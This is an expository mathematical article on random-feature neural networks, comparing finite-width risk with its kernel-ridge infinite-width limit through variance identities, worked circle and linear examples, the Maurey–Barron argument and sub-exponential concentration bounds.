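# How the risk of finite-width random-feature networks differs from its infinite-width limit, and what the bounds show about generalisation

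## The network, its risk and the limit it is compared with

A random-feature network is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Each neuron is therefore a random function of the input, called a feature, that stays fixed during training, and training is linear regression on these features. This makes the prediction error much easier to analyse than that of a fully trained network.

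A network's width is its number of hidden neurons. As the width grows to infinity, the network becomes a kernel method, which predicts from a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs. Real networks have finite width, so theorists can use a bound on the difference between a network and its infinite-width limit to judge when the simpler limit is a safe substitute.

Random features began as a way to save computing time. Kernel methods compute a similarity for every pair of training points, which is slow for large samples. *Kernels as Features* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2006) showed how to turn a kernel into a short explicit list of features by evaluating it on random unlabelled examples. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used sinusoids with random frequencies, chosen so that the average product of the features at two inputs is an unbiased estimate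 of the kernel. On a census regression task with 18,000 examples, their method with 500 random frequencies took 36 seconds and had an error of 5%. An exact support vector machine, a standard kernel method of the time, took 13 minutes and had an error of 9%. Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), analysed shallow random networks directly, without starting from a kernel.

Around 2018, theorists began using the model for a second purpose, to study lazy training, a regime in which very wide networks can learn while their weights hardly move. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) describes the random-feature network as a popular proxy for two-layer networks in that regime. Theorists still use the model. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), on the diffusion models that generate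 images and other data, obtains its kernels as infinite-width limits of random-feature networks.

### The model and its risk

For an input x with d coordinates, the network of width N is

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), with i running from 1 to N.

Here σ is the activation, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the i-th first-layer weight vector with the input, and the aᵢ are the output weights. The vectors wᵢ are drawn independently from one distribution ν. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) takes ν to be uniform on the unit sphere and gives the inputs length √d, where d is the input dimension, so the typical size of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ stays near one for any d.

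The training data are n samples yⱼ = f⋆(xⱼ) + εⱼ, where f⋆ is the target function and εⱼ is label noise with mean zero and variance τ². Ridge regression picks the output weights that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ²,

so the ridge penalty λ sets the price of large output weights.

The population risk is the expected squared error on a fresh data point, R(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]. It equals E[(f⋆(x) − f(x))²] + τ², where the first term is the excess risk and τ² is the part that no predictor can remove.

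The finite-width gap is the risk at width N minus the risk in the infinite-width limit, with all else held fixed. It is the same for population risk and excess risk because τ² doesn't depend on width and cancels. The train-test gap is one network's population risk minus its average squared error on the training sample, whereas the finite-width gap compares two predictors on the same population. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, distinguishes the two by calculating the effect of finite width separately for the training error, the test error and the difference between them.

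### Why the limit is kernel ridge regression

Write K_N(x, x′) for the average over neurons of the product of a neuron's outputs at two inputs. The terms of this average are independent and identically distributed, so by the law of large numbers

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩) → K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x′⟩)].

The function K is the limiting kernel. Now let X stand for the n training inputs, K_N(X, X) for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values among them, and K_N(x, X) for the row of values between a new input and each of them. Solving the ridge problem and rearranging gives

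f̂_N(x) = K_N(x, X) (K_N(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y → K(x, X) (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y.

The prediction depends on the neurons only through n² + n averages. Each average converges, and a positive λ keeps the inverse bounded. The expression on the right is kernel ridge regression with kernel K and the same λ. The penalty is necessary when there are fewer neurons than samples, because K_N(X, X) has rank at most N and so is not invertible on its own.

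In a two-layer network, the mean of K_N equals K at every width because each neuron's contribution has the same expectation. In deeper networks with frozen layers, the mean kernel can change with width, so Kim distinguishes an expansion around the mean kernel from one around the infinite-width kernel. Even when the two kernels coincide, the predictor can still be biased, because computing it involves inverting a matrix built from the kernel.

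*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the equivalence at infinite width is exact for any fixed n and d. Misiakiewicz and Montanari warn that convergence at each pair of inputs does not show how large N must be before the finite network behaves like the limit. When N, n and d grow together in proportion, N tends to infinity but the network never approaches the kernel predictor. The Rules-and-Facts paper uses the ratio N/d as the counterpart of width, and sends it to infinity after N, n and d.

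### Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel

An eigenfunction of K is a function ψ that keeps its shape when averaged against the kernel: E_x′[K(x, x′) ψ(x′)] equals a constant times ψ(x), and the constant is the eigenvalue. The kernel decomposes as

K(x, x′) = Σₖ ξₖ² ψₖ(x) ψₖ(x′),

where the ψₖ each have mean square one and are uncorrelated with one another over the input distribution. The symbol Σ without an index denotes the diagonal matrix with entries ξ₁², ξ₂² and so on, in decreasing order. The target has its own coefficients, f⋆ = Σₖ βₖ ψₖ. Defilippis and colleagues obtain the same objects from a single neuron, by expanding σ(⟨w, x⟩) as Σₖ ξₖ ψₖ(x) φₖ(w), with a matching set of functions φₖ of the weights. They call the ξₖ eigenvalues, so the kernel's eigenvalues are the squares of theirs.

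In terms of this decomposition, kernel ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus λ Σₖ gₖ²/ξₖ² over functions g = Σₖ gₖ ψₖ. A coefficient of a given size therefore adds more to the penalty when its direction has a small eigenvalue.

A case with two input coordinates can be worked out by hand. Put the inputs on a circle of radius √2, at a uniformly random angle θ, and the weight vectors on the unit circle, at a uniformly random angle φ. Take the activation σ(t) = t + t². Then ⟨w, x⟩ = √2 cos(θ − φ), and a neuron's output is

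1 + √2 cos(θ − φ) + cos 2(θ − φ).

Averaging the product of two such outputs over φ gives K = 1 + cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ, where Δ is the angle between the two inputs. The eigenfunctions are 1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ and √2 sin 2θ, and Σ = diag(1, ½, ½, ¼, ¼). The penalty for fitting one unit of √2 cos 2θ is 4λ, compared with λ for one unit of the constant. If the target contains cos 3θ, a network of any width will fail to fit that component, because no neuron's output contains it. On a sphere in d dimensions, polynomials called spherical harmonics replace these sines and cosines, and for a typical activation infinitely many eigenvalues are positive.

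### Three ways to choose the output weights

"The error at finite width" can refer to three different things, depending on where the output weights come from.

The output weights may come from a formula fixed in advance, aᵢ = α(wᵢ)/√N for some function α. The network is then the average (1/N) Σᵢ α(wᵢ) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), which converges to the integral f_∞(x) = ∫ α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩) ν(dw) as N grows. The limiting excess risk is the mean squared distance between f_∞ and f⋆, which is zero only if α makes f_∞ match f⋆. In the circle example, α = 2 cos φ gives f_∞ = √2 cos θ exactly. This method involves no training, but finding the right α requires knowing the target. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* uses such a formula to prove that good output weights exist for most draws of the neurons. It bounds the error of learning from a finite sample separately.

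One can instead choose the best output weights for N given neurons, as if data were unlimited and λ were zero. The excess risk is then the minimum of E[(f⋆(x) − f(x))²] over the aᵢ. It never exceeds the error from weights set by a formula on the same neurons, and adding a neuron never raises it, because the new output weight can be zero. As N grows, it falls to the squared size of any part of f⋆ outside the eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, or to zero if there is no such part. On the circle, any five neurons at distinct angles can reproduce √2 cos θ exactly, but the formula weights 2 cos φᵢ/√5 on those neurons generally do not.

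In practice, a ridge fit to n noisy samples sets the weights, and R(n, N) is the resulting excess risk. Its infinite-width limit, R(n, ∞), is the excess risk of kernel ridge regression on the same samples with the same λ, and is usually well above zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari write R(∞, N) for the error of the best weights, so the two limits are easy to confuse in their notation. On the circle, five neurons already represent every function the kernel can, so R(∞, 5) has reached its limit. A ridge fit on those five neurons still differs from kernel ridge regression, because K_N differs from K and the fit therefore penalises the five directions differently.

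The gap for fitted weights can also be negative. Suppose the target is zero, the labels are pure noise and λ is tiny. A single neuron has one coefficient to fit and averages the noise over all n samples, while a kernel with many positive eigenvalues fits each noisy label closely, so the narrower network has lower risk. A small error for formula weights guarantees a small error for the best weights, but neither bounds the error of the fitted weights without a further argument about noise and sample size.

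### What "expected risk" averages over

The risk is an average over a fresh test point, but it can still depend on three random quantities: the first-layer weights W, the training inputs X and the label noise ε. With formula weights or the best weights there is no training sample, so the risk is random only through W. "Expected risk" then means the average over W, and the infinite-width risk is a fixed number. With fitted weights, the risk depends on all three quantities, and the risk of the kernel limit is still random through X and ε.

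Papers differ in which sources of randomness they average over. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, define the risk for one fixed draw of all the random quantities and then show that, as the dimensions grow, it concentrates around its average over W, X and ε. Defilippis and colleagues average over the label noise and leave the risk random in W and X, so the "variance" in their bias-variance split is the part due to noise and excludes the spread between draws of the neurons. Kim fixes the sample, with labels a deterministic function of the inputs, and averages only over the neurons. Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, also condition on the data and use only the randomness of the weights. A gap conditional on the data measures only what would change if one redrew the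 neurons and kept the data set.

### Output scaling and the ridge penalty

Many papers, including that of Celentano and colleagues, put 1/N in front of the sum instead of N^(−1/2), which makes the network an average over neurons and its limit an integral. The two forms describe the same functions. If f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), then cᵢ = √N aᵢ, and the ridge term λ Σᵢ aᵢ² becomes (λ/N) Σᵢ cᵢ². With no factor in front of the sum, the same term becomes λN Σᵢ cᵢ². Some papers divide the squared error by n, which divides the coefficient by n as well.

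The conversion determines which limit the network approaches. If the scaling changes from N^(−1/2) to 1/N but the penalty coefficient stays at λ, this is equivalent to a coefficient of Nλ in the original scaling, and the predictor shrinks to zero as the width grows. If the features are unscaled and the coefficient stays at λ, the equivalent coefficient is λ/N, which vanishes as the width grows, and the limit is a kernel predictor with no regularisation. The choice of scaling makes no difference only for exact interpolation with the smallest output weights, where there is no λ.

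The table translates four of the sources into the present notation, with λ′ for each source's own penalty parameter.

| Source | Symbols for width and samples | Factor before the sum | Squared error | Ridge term | Value of λ here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misiakiewicz and Montanari | N, n | N^(−1/2) | summed | λ′ Σᵢ aᵢ² | λ′ |
| Defilippis and colleagues | p, n | N^(−1/2) | summed | λ′ Σᵢ aᵢ² | λ′ |
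| Mei and Montanari | N, n | none | averaged | (Nλ′/d) Σᵢ aᵢ² | nλ′/d |
| Kim | n, N | none | averaged | λ′ Σᵢ aᵢ² | nλ′/N |

Mei and Montanari include the factor N in the ridge term, so their λ′ can stay fixed as the network widens. In Kim's convention, λ′ must grow in proportion to the width for the same kernel predictor to be the limit of every network in the sequence.

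## Computing the average gap when the output weights are fixed

When a formula sets the output weights, the average finite-width gap has an exact expression, and deriving it takes nothing harder than the variance of a mean. As before, the network is

f_N(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ α(wᵢ) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

with limit f_∞(x) = E_w[α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩)]. Write R_N and R_∞ for their population risks.

### The identity

Hold an input x fixed and let Zᵢ = α(wᵢ) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) be the contribution of neuron i. The Zᵢ are independent and share one distribution, whose mean is f_∞(x). The error at x splits into two parts, f⋆ − f_N = (f⋆ − f_∞) + (f_∞ − f_N). The first part is not random and the second has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes when one squares and averages over the neurons:

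E_W[(f⋆(x) − f_N(x))²] = (f⋆(x) − f_∞(x))² + E_W[(f_N(x) − f_∞(x))²].

Since f_N is the mean of the Zᵢ, the last term equals

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(Zᵢ − f_∞(x))(Zⱼ − f_∞(x))].

For i ≠ j the two factors are independent with mean zero, so their product averages to zero. That leaves N terms, each equal to the variance of one neuron's contribution, and dividing by N² gives Var_w[α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩)]/N. It remains to average over x. The label noise cancels, so

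E[R_N] − R_∞ = (1/N) E_x Var_w[α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩)].

Call the average variance on the right V. Writing each variance as a mean square minus a squared mean gives a form that is easier to compute:

V = E_w[α(w)² E_x σ(⟨w, x⟩)²] − E_x[f_∞(x)²].

The identity requires only that the first term, the second moment of the representation, is finite. The target does not appear in V, so the identity holds even if f_∞ differs from f⋆. The average gap is never negative, unlike the gap for fitted weights. A single draw can have a smaller or larger gap than the average, and how much larger depends on the tails of α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩).

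The derivation assumes that α(wᵢ) depends only on wᵢ. If the output weights are fitted, each one depends on all the neurons, so the terms with i ≠ j no longer vanish.

In the circle example, σ(t) = t + t², α = 2 cos φ and f_∞ = √2 cos θ. The mean square of α is 2, the mean square of a neuron's output is 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 for every w, and the mean square of f_∞ is 1, so V = 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4. With five neurons, the formula weights have an average excess risk of 4/5 = 0.8, compared with a target mean square of 1, while the best weights on the same neurons have zero excess risk.

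Published bounds are often looser than the identity because they replace the neuron's mean square with its largest value. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) bounds the variance at each input by the squared maximum of the feature times the mean square of α, divided by the width. On the circle, this bound is 23.3/N, nearly six times the exact value.

### Where the dimension enters

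The derivation does not depend on the input dimension d. The average runs over neurons, and the mean of N independent terms has 1/N of the variance of one term, whatever the value of d. For methods that approximate a function piece by piece, the number of pieces needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with d.

Reducing the average gap to ε takes N = V/ε neurons, so the dimension d affects N through V, which can depend on d in any way. E, Ma and Wu (2019) conclude in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* that the best rate one can hope for in high dimensions is that of Monte Carlo sampling, so they compare methods by the size of the constant rather than the exponent of N.

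The small gain from better sampling confirms that the exponent has little room to improve. *The Finite Neuron Method and Convergence Analysis* (2020) reports that Klusowski and Barron improved the error by a factor of N^(1/d) with stratified sampling, which spreads the neurons more evenly than independent draws. That factor is about 1.10 at d = 100 and N = 10,000.

### Two linear targets

Suppose w is uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the inputs have identity covariance and a distribution symmetric about zero, and the target is ⟨β, x⟩ with |β| = 1. The target has mean square 1, so a predictor that always outputs zero has excess risk 1. The distribution of w is unchanged by rotation, so the average of wwᵀ is I/d.

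With the identity activation σ(t) = t, choose α(w) = d⟨β, w⟩. The limit is

f_∞(x) = d E_w[⟨β, w⟩⟨w, x⟩] = d · ⟨β, x⟩/d = ⟨β, x⟩,

so R_∞ is just the label noise. For the second moment, E_x⟨w, x⟩² = |w|² = 1 for every w, and E_w[d²⟨β, w⟩²] = d²/d = d. Subtracting the mean square of f_∞ gives V = d − 1, and the average gap is

(d − 1)/N.

At d = 100 and N = 1,000, the average gap is 0.099. At N = 50 it is 1.98, so a network with these weights does worse on average than predicting zero.

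With the ReLU activation σ(t) = max(t, 0), choose α(w) = 2d⟨β, w⟩. Since max(t, 0) = (t + |t|)/2, the limit has two parts. The part with t gives ⟨β, x⟩, as before. The part with |t| is d E_w[⟨β, w⟩ |⟨w, x⟩|], and it is zero because replacing w by −w reverses its sign. For the second moment, the symmetry of the inputs means that the ReLU keeps half of the mean square of ⟨w, x⟩, so E_x σ(⟨w, x⟩)² = ½. The mean square of α is 4d²/d = 4d. Hence V = 4d × ½ − 1 and the average gap is

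(2d − 1)/N,

or 0.0199 at d = 100 and N = 10,000. The ReLU costs about twice as much as the identity activation. The |t| part averages out in the limit, but at finite width it adds d to the variance.

No other α gives a smaller V with these activations and this ν. A neuron's mean square output is the same for every w, so V depends on α only through its mean square, and the two choices above have the smallest mean square among all functions that reproduce the target. E and colleagues and Daniely both note that this smallest mean square is the target's squared norm in the kernel's function space. In terms of the kernel's eigenvalues, it is Σₖ βₖ²/ξₖ², the same quantity that kernel ridge regression multiplies by λ. Linear functions have eigenvalue 1/d under the identity activation and 1/(4d) under the ReLU, which gives d and 4d again.

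### Refitting the output weights

The gap of (d − 1)/N for the identity activation is a poor guide to the excess risk the neurons can achieve with better output weights. A network with this activation computes ⟨v, x⟩ for some v in the span of w₁, …, w_N, and its excess risk is |β − v|². Once N ≥ d, the random directions span the whole space with probability one, so some choice of output weights makes v equal to β. The excess risk is then zero, whereas the formula gives 0.099 at d = 100 and N = 1,000.

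When N < d, the best v is the projection of β onto a random N-dimensional subspace. This captures N/d of the squared length of β on average, leaving an average error of 1 − N/d. At d = 100 and N = 50, the average error is 0.5, compared with 1.98 for the formula. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that if N ≤ d/2, the squared error is at least ¼ for every choice of output weights, except with a probability exponentially small in d.

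The best weights never do worse than the formula weights, so the average best-fit risk is at most R_∞ + V/N. Multiplying α by a suitable constant c < 1 can tighten this bound. In the examples above, this adds (1 − c)² to the limiting risk but shrinks the variance term to c²V/N. The best c gives an average excess risk of V/(N + V), which is always below 1. For the identity activation at N = 50, this is 0.66, much closer to the true value of 0.5.

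Refitting the output weights lowers the ReLU network's error at every width, but not to zero if the inputs have, for example, a Gaussian distribution. Each neuron puts a crease in the function along its own hyperplane, and a linear target has no creases.

Even for the identity activation, the error at N = d is zero only with noiseless, unlimited data. When the number of random directions equals the dimension, the directions are often close to linearly dependent, so the output weights that solve the problem exactly can be very large. Such weights would be a disadvantage with a ridge penalty or noisy labels.

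### The sampling argument of Maurey and Barron

The variance calculation is older than its use for random features. Pisier (1981), in *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey*, published an argument by Bernard Maurey that uses it to prove that good approximations exist. Suppose a function f is an average, possibly over infinitely many elements, of functions whose mean square is at most B². If N of them are drawn at random from the distribution that defines the average, then by the identity, the mean squared distance between f and the plain average of the draws is at most (B² − E_x f²)/N. At least one set of N draws must do as well as the mean, so some N elements achieve that error.

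Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this rate for neural networks. The squared error is of order 1/N for functions whose Fourier transform has a bounded first moment, meaning that |ω| times the size of the transform at frequency ω has a finite integral. Earlier theorems had shown that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function but, as Berzal (2026) points out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, they did not quantify how quickly the error falls as one adds neurons.

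Recent papers still use this method. *Barron Space Representations for Elliptic PDEs with Homogeneous Boundary Conditions* (2025) calls it the standard approach and applies it with an error measure that includes the error in the derivatives. *Variable-Coefficient Parabolic Equations and Finite-Horizon Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations in Augmented Spectral Barron Spaces* (2026) uses it in a short proof to build a cosine network, drawing each neuron's frequency with probability proportional to the size of the target's Fourier transform at that frequency.

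In the Maurey–Barron argument, the sampling distribution comes from the target, whereas a random-feature network draws its neurons from a ν chosen without knowing the target. In the linear example, suppose w is β or −β with probability ½ each, a distribution that depends on the target, and let α(β) = 2 and α(−β) = −2. For the ReLU, the limit is max(⟨β, x⟩, 0) − max(−⟨β, x⟩, 0) = ⟨β, x⟩, and V = 4 × ½ − 1 = 1, so the gap is 1/N in every dimension. Drawing w uniformly from the sphere instead makes the gap 2d − 1 times as large, a factor of 199 at d = 100.

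E and colleagues make the relation precise for ReLU networks. Each sampling distribution has its own kernel and its own space of functions with finite second moment, and their Barron space is the union of all these spaces. The Barron norm is the smallest size of a representation over all distributions, whereas the kernel norm holds ν fixed. Their version of the theorem bounds the squared error by 3/N times the squared Barron norm. The factor of 3 allows the theorem to guarantee that the same draw also has moderate weights. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a draw violates the error bound is at most slightly above ⅓, and the probability that it violates the weight bound is at most slightly above ½. These sum to less than one, so some draw satisfies both.

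Barron's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for random-feature networks, which are linear methods once their neurons are drawn. *Lᵖ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022) notes that neural networks approximate Barron's functions at a rate that does not depend on the input dimension d, but linear methods suffer the curse of dimensionality on the same class.

### The mean-field comparison

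A 1/N gap also appears for networks whose first layer is free to move. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat a network as a distribution over neurons, where a neuron θ includes both its first-layer weights and its output weight. The squared-error risk then contains an average, over all N² pairs of neurons, of U(θ, θ′), the mean product of the two neurons' outputs. In N of those pairs a neuron meets itself. Such self-pairs carry no weight in an infinite network, so if the neurons are independent draws from a distribution ρ, the average gap is

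(1/N) {E U(θ, θ) − E U(θ₁, θ₂)},

with θ₁ and θ₂ independent. Setting θ = (α(w), w) turns this into V/N.

Mei and colleagues apply the formula to the best distribution ρ⋆, which depends on the target. Sampling N neurons from ρ⋆ gives a network whose average risk exceeds the infinite-width optimum by at most K/N, where K bounds the mean of U(θ, θ). Any N neurons also form a distribution, so no finite network has lower risk than the infinite-width optimum. The lowest risk at width N is therefore within K/N of the lowest risk at infinite width.

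The mean-field and random-feature limits differ despite the shared rate, because the mean-field limit minimises over all distributions of neurons, while the random-feature limit keeps ν fixed. The K/N bound applies to the best parameters, which training may not find. During stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps, the mean-field bound on the difference between the finite-width risk and its limit is of order √(D/N) up to logarithms, where D is the number of parameters per neuron. This bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with training time.

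### How large the representation must be

For random features, then, everything rests on whether the target has a representation f⋆ = E_w[α(w) σ(⟨w, ·⟩)] under the given ν, and on how large its second moment is. The linear targets were an easy case, with a moment proportional to d. A product of two coordinates is already much harder. Take Gaussian inputs, σ(t) = t² and the target x₁x₂, which again has mean square 1. On the sphere the average of w₁²w₂² is 1/(d(d + 2)), so α(w) = ½ d(d + 2) w₁w₂ reproduces the target, and

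V = ¾ d(d + 2) − 1.

At d = 100 this is 7,649. An average gap of 0.01 takes 764,900 neurons, compared with 9,900 for the linear target under the identity activation.

For general polynomials of degree k, Yehudai and Shamir bound the largest value of α by a quantity that grows like (12d)^(2k²). The bound comes from one construction and is loose even at k = 1. For a linear target at d = 100 it is 1.44 million, though α(w) = 3d⟨β, w⟩ works for their distribution of weights and never exceeds 300. The α required does grow with degree, however, and for some targets, such as a single ReLU neuron with large weights, they prove that either the width or the output weights must be exponentially large in d.

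Some targets have no representation with a finite second moment, but functions that have one can approximate them arbitrarily well. For such a target, one can choose a different α for each width N to balance the distance between f_∞ and f⋆ against V/N. The risk still falls to the noise level as N grows, but the 1/N rate is no longer guaranteed.

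## Bounding the fluctuations: moments and sub-exponential tails

V/N is the gap in risk averaged over random draws of the neurons. A given network uses only one draw, and its risk can differ from the infinite-width risk by far more than V/N. How much more depends on whether the infinite-width network fits the target and on how heavy the tails of one neuron's contribution are.

### Two terms of different size

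For functions of the input, let ⟨f, g⟩ = E_x[f(x) g(x)] and ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. Writing f⋆ − f_N as (f⋆ − f_∞) − (f_N − f_∞) and expanding the square gives

R_N − R_∞ = −2⟨f⋆ − f_∞, f_N − f_∞⟩ + ‖f_N − f_∞‖².

Averaging over the neurons removes the first term, but for a single draw both terms matter.

The first term equals −(2/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − E Yᵢ), where Yᵢ = α(wᵢ) E_x[(f⋆(x) − f_∞(x)) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)] depends only on neuron i. It has mean zero and standard deviation 2√(Var Y/N), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Var Y ≤ ‖f⋆ − f_∞‖² V. The second term is never negative and has mean V/N. The gap therefore has a mean of order 1/N and fluctuations of order N^(−1/2).

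In the circle example, σ(t) = t + t², α = 2 cos φ and f_∞ = √2 cos θ. If the target is now √2 cos θ + √2 cos 2θ, the limit lacks the √2 cos 2θ part and has an excess risk of 1. Yᵢ = √2 cos φᵢ cos 2φᵢ has variance ½, so the first term has standard deviation √(2/N). At N = 10,000 this is 0.014, while the second term has mean 4/N = 0.0004. The standard deviation is 35 times the average gap, and nearly half of all draws have a lower risk than the limit.

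If the limit fits the target, f⋆ − f_∞ is zero and the first term vanishes for every draw, not just on average. The second term remains, with standard deviation about √(2 tr C²)/N, where C is the covariance of one neuron's contribution, viewed as a random function of the input. On the circle this gives 3.5/N, nearly as large as the mean of 4/N. For the linear target with the identity activation at d = 100, the standard deviation is 14/N and the mean is 99/N. The gap varies less relative to its mean in this case because the error spreads over 100 directions, whose fluctuations partly cancel.

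A similar pattern may hold in trained residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) prove that the part of the hidden-state error that depends on hidden width is at most of order √q, where q is the embedding dimension divided by the product of hidden width and depth. They conjecture that this part of the error is only of order q in the output, a rate that fits their experiments well. Their heuristic is that centred fluctuations average out in the output layer, while pairwise interactions between them leave a remainder with non-zero mean.

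### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables

A bound on a single draw needs more than a variance: it needs to limit how often one neuron contributes something very large. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian if it satisfies any of these conditions for some finite K:

- tails: P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²) for all t ≥ 0
- moments: (E|X|^p)^(1/p) ≤ K√p for all p ≥ 1
- exponential moment: E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2.

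It is sub-exponential if it satisfies the weaker versions:

- tails: P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K) for all t ≥ 0
- moments: (E|X|^p)^(1/p) ≤ Kp for all p ≥ 1
- exponential moment: E exp(|X|/K) ≤ 2.

Within each list, the conditions are equivalent up to a constant factor in K. The smallest K that satisfies the last condition is the ψ₂ norm of X in the first list and the ψ₁ norm in the second. A standard normal variable has ψ₂ norm √(8/3), or about 1.63, and its square has ψ₁ norm 8/3.

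The equivalence has a three-step proof, given here for the sub-exponential list. If E exp(|X|/K) ≤ 2, Markov's inequality gives the tail bound with the same K. Integrating that tail gives E|X|^p ≤ 2K^p Γ(p + 1), which implies the moment condition with 2K in place of K. Finally, if the moment condition holds with K, the inequality p! ≥ (p/e)^p bounds the order-p term in the power series for E exp(|X|/K′) by (eK/K′)^p, so the series is at most 2 when K′ = 2eK.

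Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent in the training of overparameterized artificial neural networks*, use a fourth description with two parameters, here called v and b. A variable is (v, b)-sub-exponential if

E exp(s(X − E X)) ≤ exp(s²v²/2) for all |s| < 1/b.

This separates the typical spread v from the scale b at which the heavier tail dominates, whereas the ψ₁ norm combines them into a single number.

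### Why products of features are sub-exponential

Kernel entries and squared errors both contain products of two random quantities. If each factor is sub-Gaussian, the product is sub-exponential. To prove it, let a and c be the ψ₂ norms of X and Y. Since |XY|/(ac) ≤ X²/(2a²) + Y²/(2c²), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E exp(|XY|/(ac)) ≤ (E exp(X²/a²))^(1/2) (E exp(Y²/c²))^(1/2) ≤ 2.

The ψ₁ norm of XY is at most the product of the ψ₂ norms of X and Y. The proof doesn't require X and Y to be independent, which matters because the two factors in a kernel entry, σ(⟨w, x⟩) and σ(⟨w, x′⟩), share the same w. Subtracting the mean afterwards multiplies the ψ₁ norm by at most 1 + 1/ln 2, or about 2.44.

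The product of two sub-Gaussian variables usually isn't sub-Gaussian. For example, the square of a standard normal variable exceeds t with a probability that falls roughly like exp(−t/2), far more slowly than exp(−t²). Jentzen and Kröger give explicit parameters for the normal case. If X and Y are independent standard normal variables, X² is (2, 4)-sub-exponential and XY is (√2, √2)-sub-exponential. Both results still hold after multiplying by an independent variable that is 0 or 1. If ⟨w, x⟩ is standard normal, its sign is independent of its square, so the squared output of a ReLU neuron is also (2, 4)-sub-exponential.

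A product of more than two sub-Gaussian factors need not be sub-exponential. For the target x₁x₂ with σ(t) = t², the contribution α(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) has degree four in the weights. With Gaussian weights, its tail falls only like exp(−c√t), so it has no finite exponential moment. Hypercontractivity still gives moment bounds, because it bounds the high moments of a polynomial in the weights in terms of its variance.

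### Bernstein's inequality

Let X₁, …, X_N be independent with mean zero, and suppose that E|Xᵢ|^p ≤ ½ p! v² b^(p−2) for every integer p ≥ 2. Bernstein's inequality is

P(|(1/N) Σᵢ Xᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−N t² / (2(v² + bt))).

A variable with mean zero and ψ₁ norm K satisfies the moment condition with v² = 2K² and b = K, because u^p/p! ≤ exp(u) − 1 for u ≥ 0. If the variance is smaller than 2K², checking the moments directly often gives a smaller v.

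When t is much smaller than v²/b, the first term of the denominator dominates and the bound is close to 2 exp(−Nt²/(2v²)), as for a normal variable. Deviations in this range come from many neurons each contributing slightly too much. When t is much larger than v²/b, the bound is close to 2 exp(−Nt/(2b)). Here a single neuron can cause the whole deviation by contributing about Nt, which has a probability of roughly exp(−Nt/b).

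Jentzen and Kröger's proof of a close variant shows where the ranges come from. For a (v, b)-sub-exponential variable, Markov's inequality applied to exp(s(X − E X)) bounds the upper tail by exp(s²v²/2 − st). The best choice is s = t/v², which gives exp(−t²/(2v²)). That choice is available only while t/v² < 1/b. Beyond this point, the proof lets s approach 1/b and gets at most exp(−t/(2b)). A mean of N independent terms is (v/√N, b/N)-sub-exponential, so

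P(|(1/N) Σᵢ Xᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(N/2) min(t²/v², t/b)).

For a failure probability δ, the deviation lies in the Gaussian range once N ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) (b/v)². With b = v and δ = 10⁻⁶, this requires 30 neurons. If rare neurons contribute so much that b = 100v, it requires about 290,000.

Jentzen and Kröger apply the bound to a matrix that governs gradient descent on the first layer, at its random starting point. The matrix has one entry for each pair of the n training inputs, and each entry is a sum over neurons. They want every normalised entry to be within μ/(4n) of its mean, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean matrix. Up to constants, this requires a width of at least ln(2n²/δ) times the larger of (n/μ)² and n/μ. The (n/μ)² term comes from the Gaussian range and the n/μ term from the exponential range. The logarithm contains n² because the bound must hold for all the entries at once.

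### Which inequality to use

The table compares bounds on the average of N = 10,000 independent mean-zero terms. Under each bound, the average exceeds the listed deviation with probability at most 10⁻⁶.

| What one knows about each term | Inequality | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | Chebyshev | 10 |
| Variance 1 and fourth moment 9 | Markov, applied to the fourth power of the mean | 0.42 |
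| Moment condition with v = b = 1 | Bernstein | 0.055 |
| Values between −1 and 1 | Hoeffding | 0.054 |
| Standard normal distribution | Exact calculation | 0.049 |

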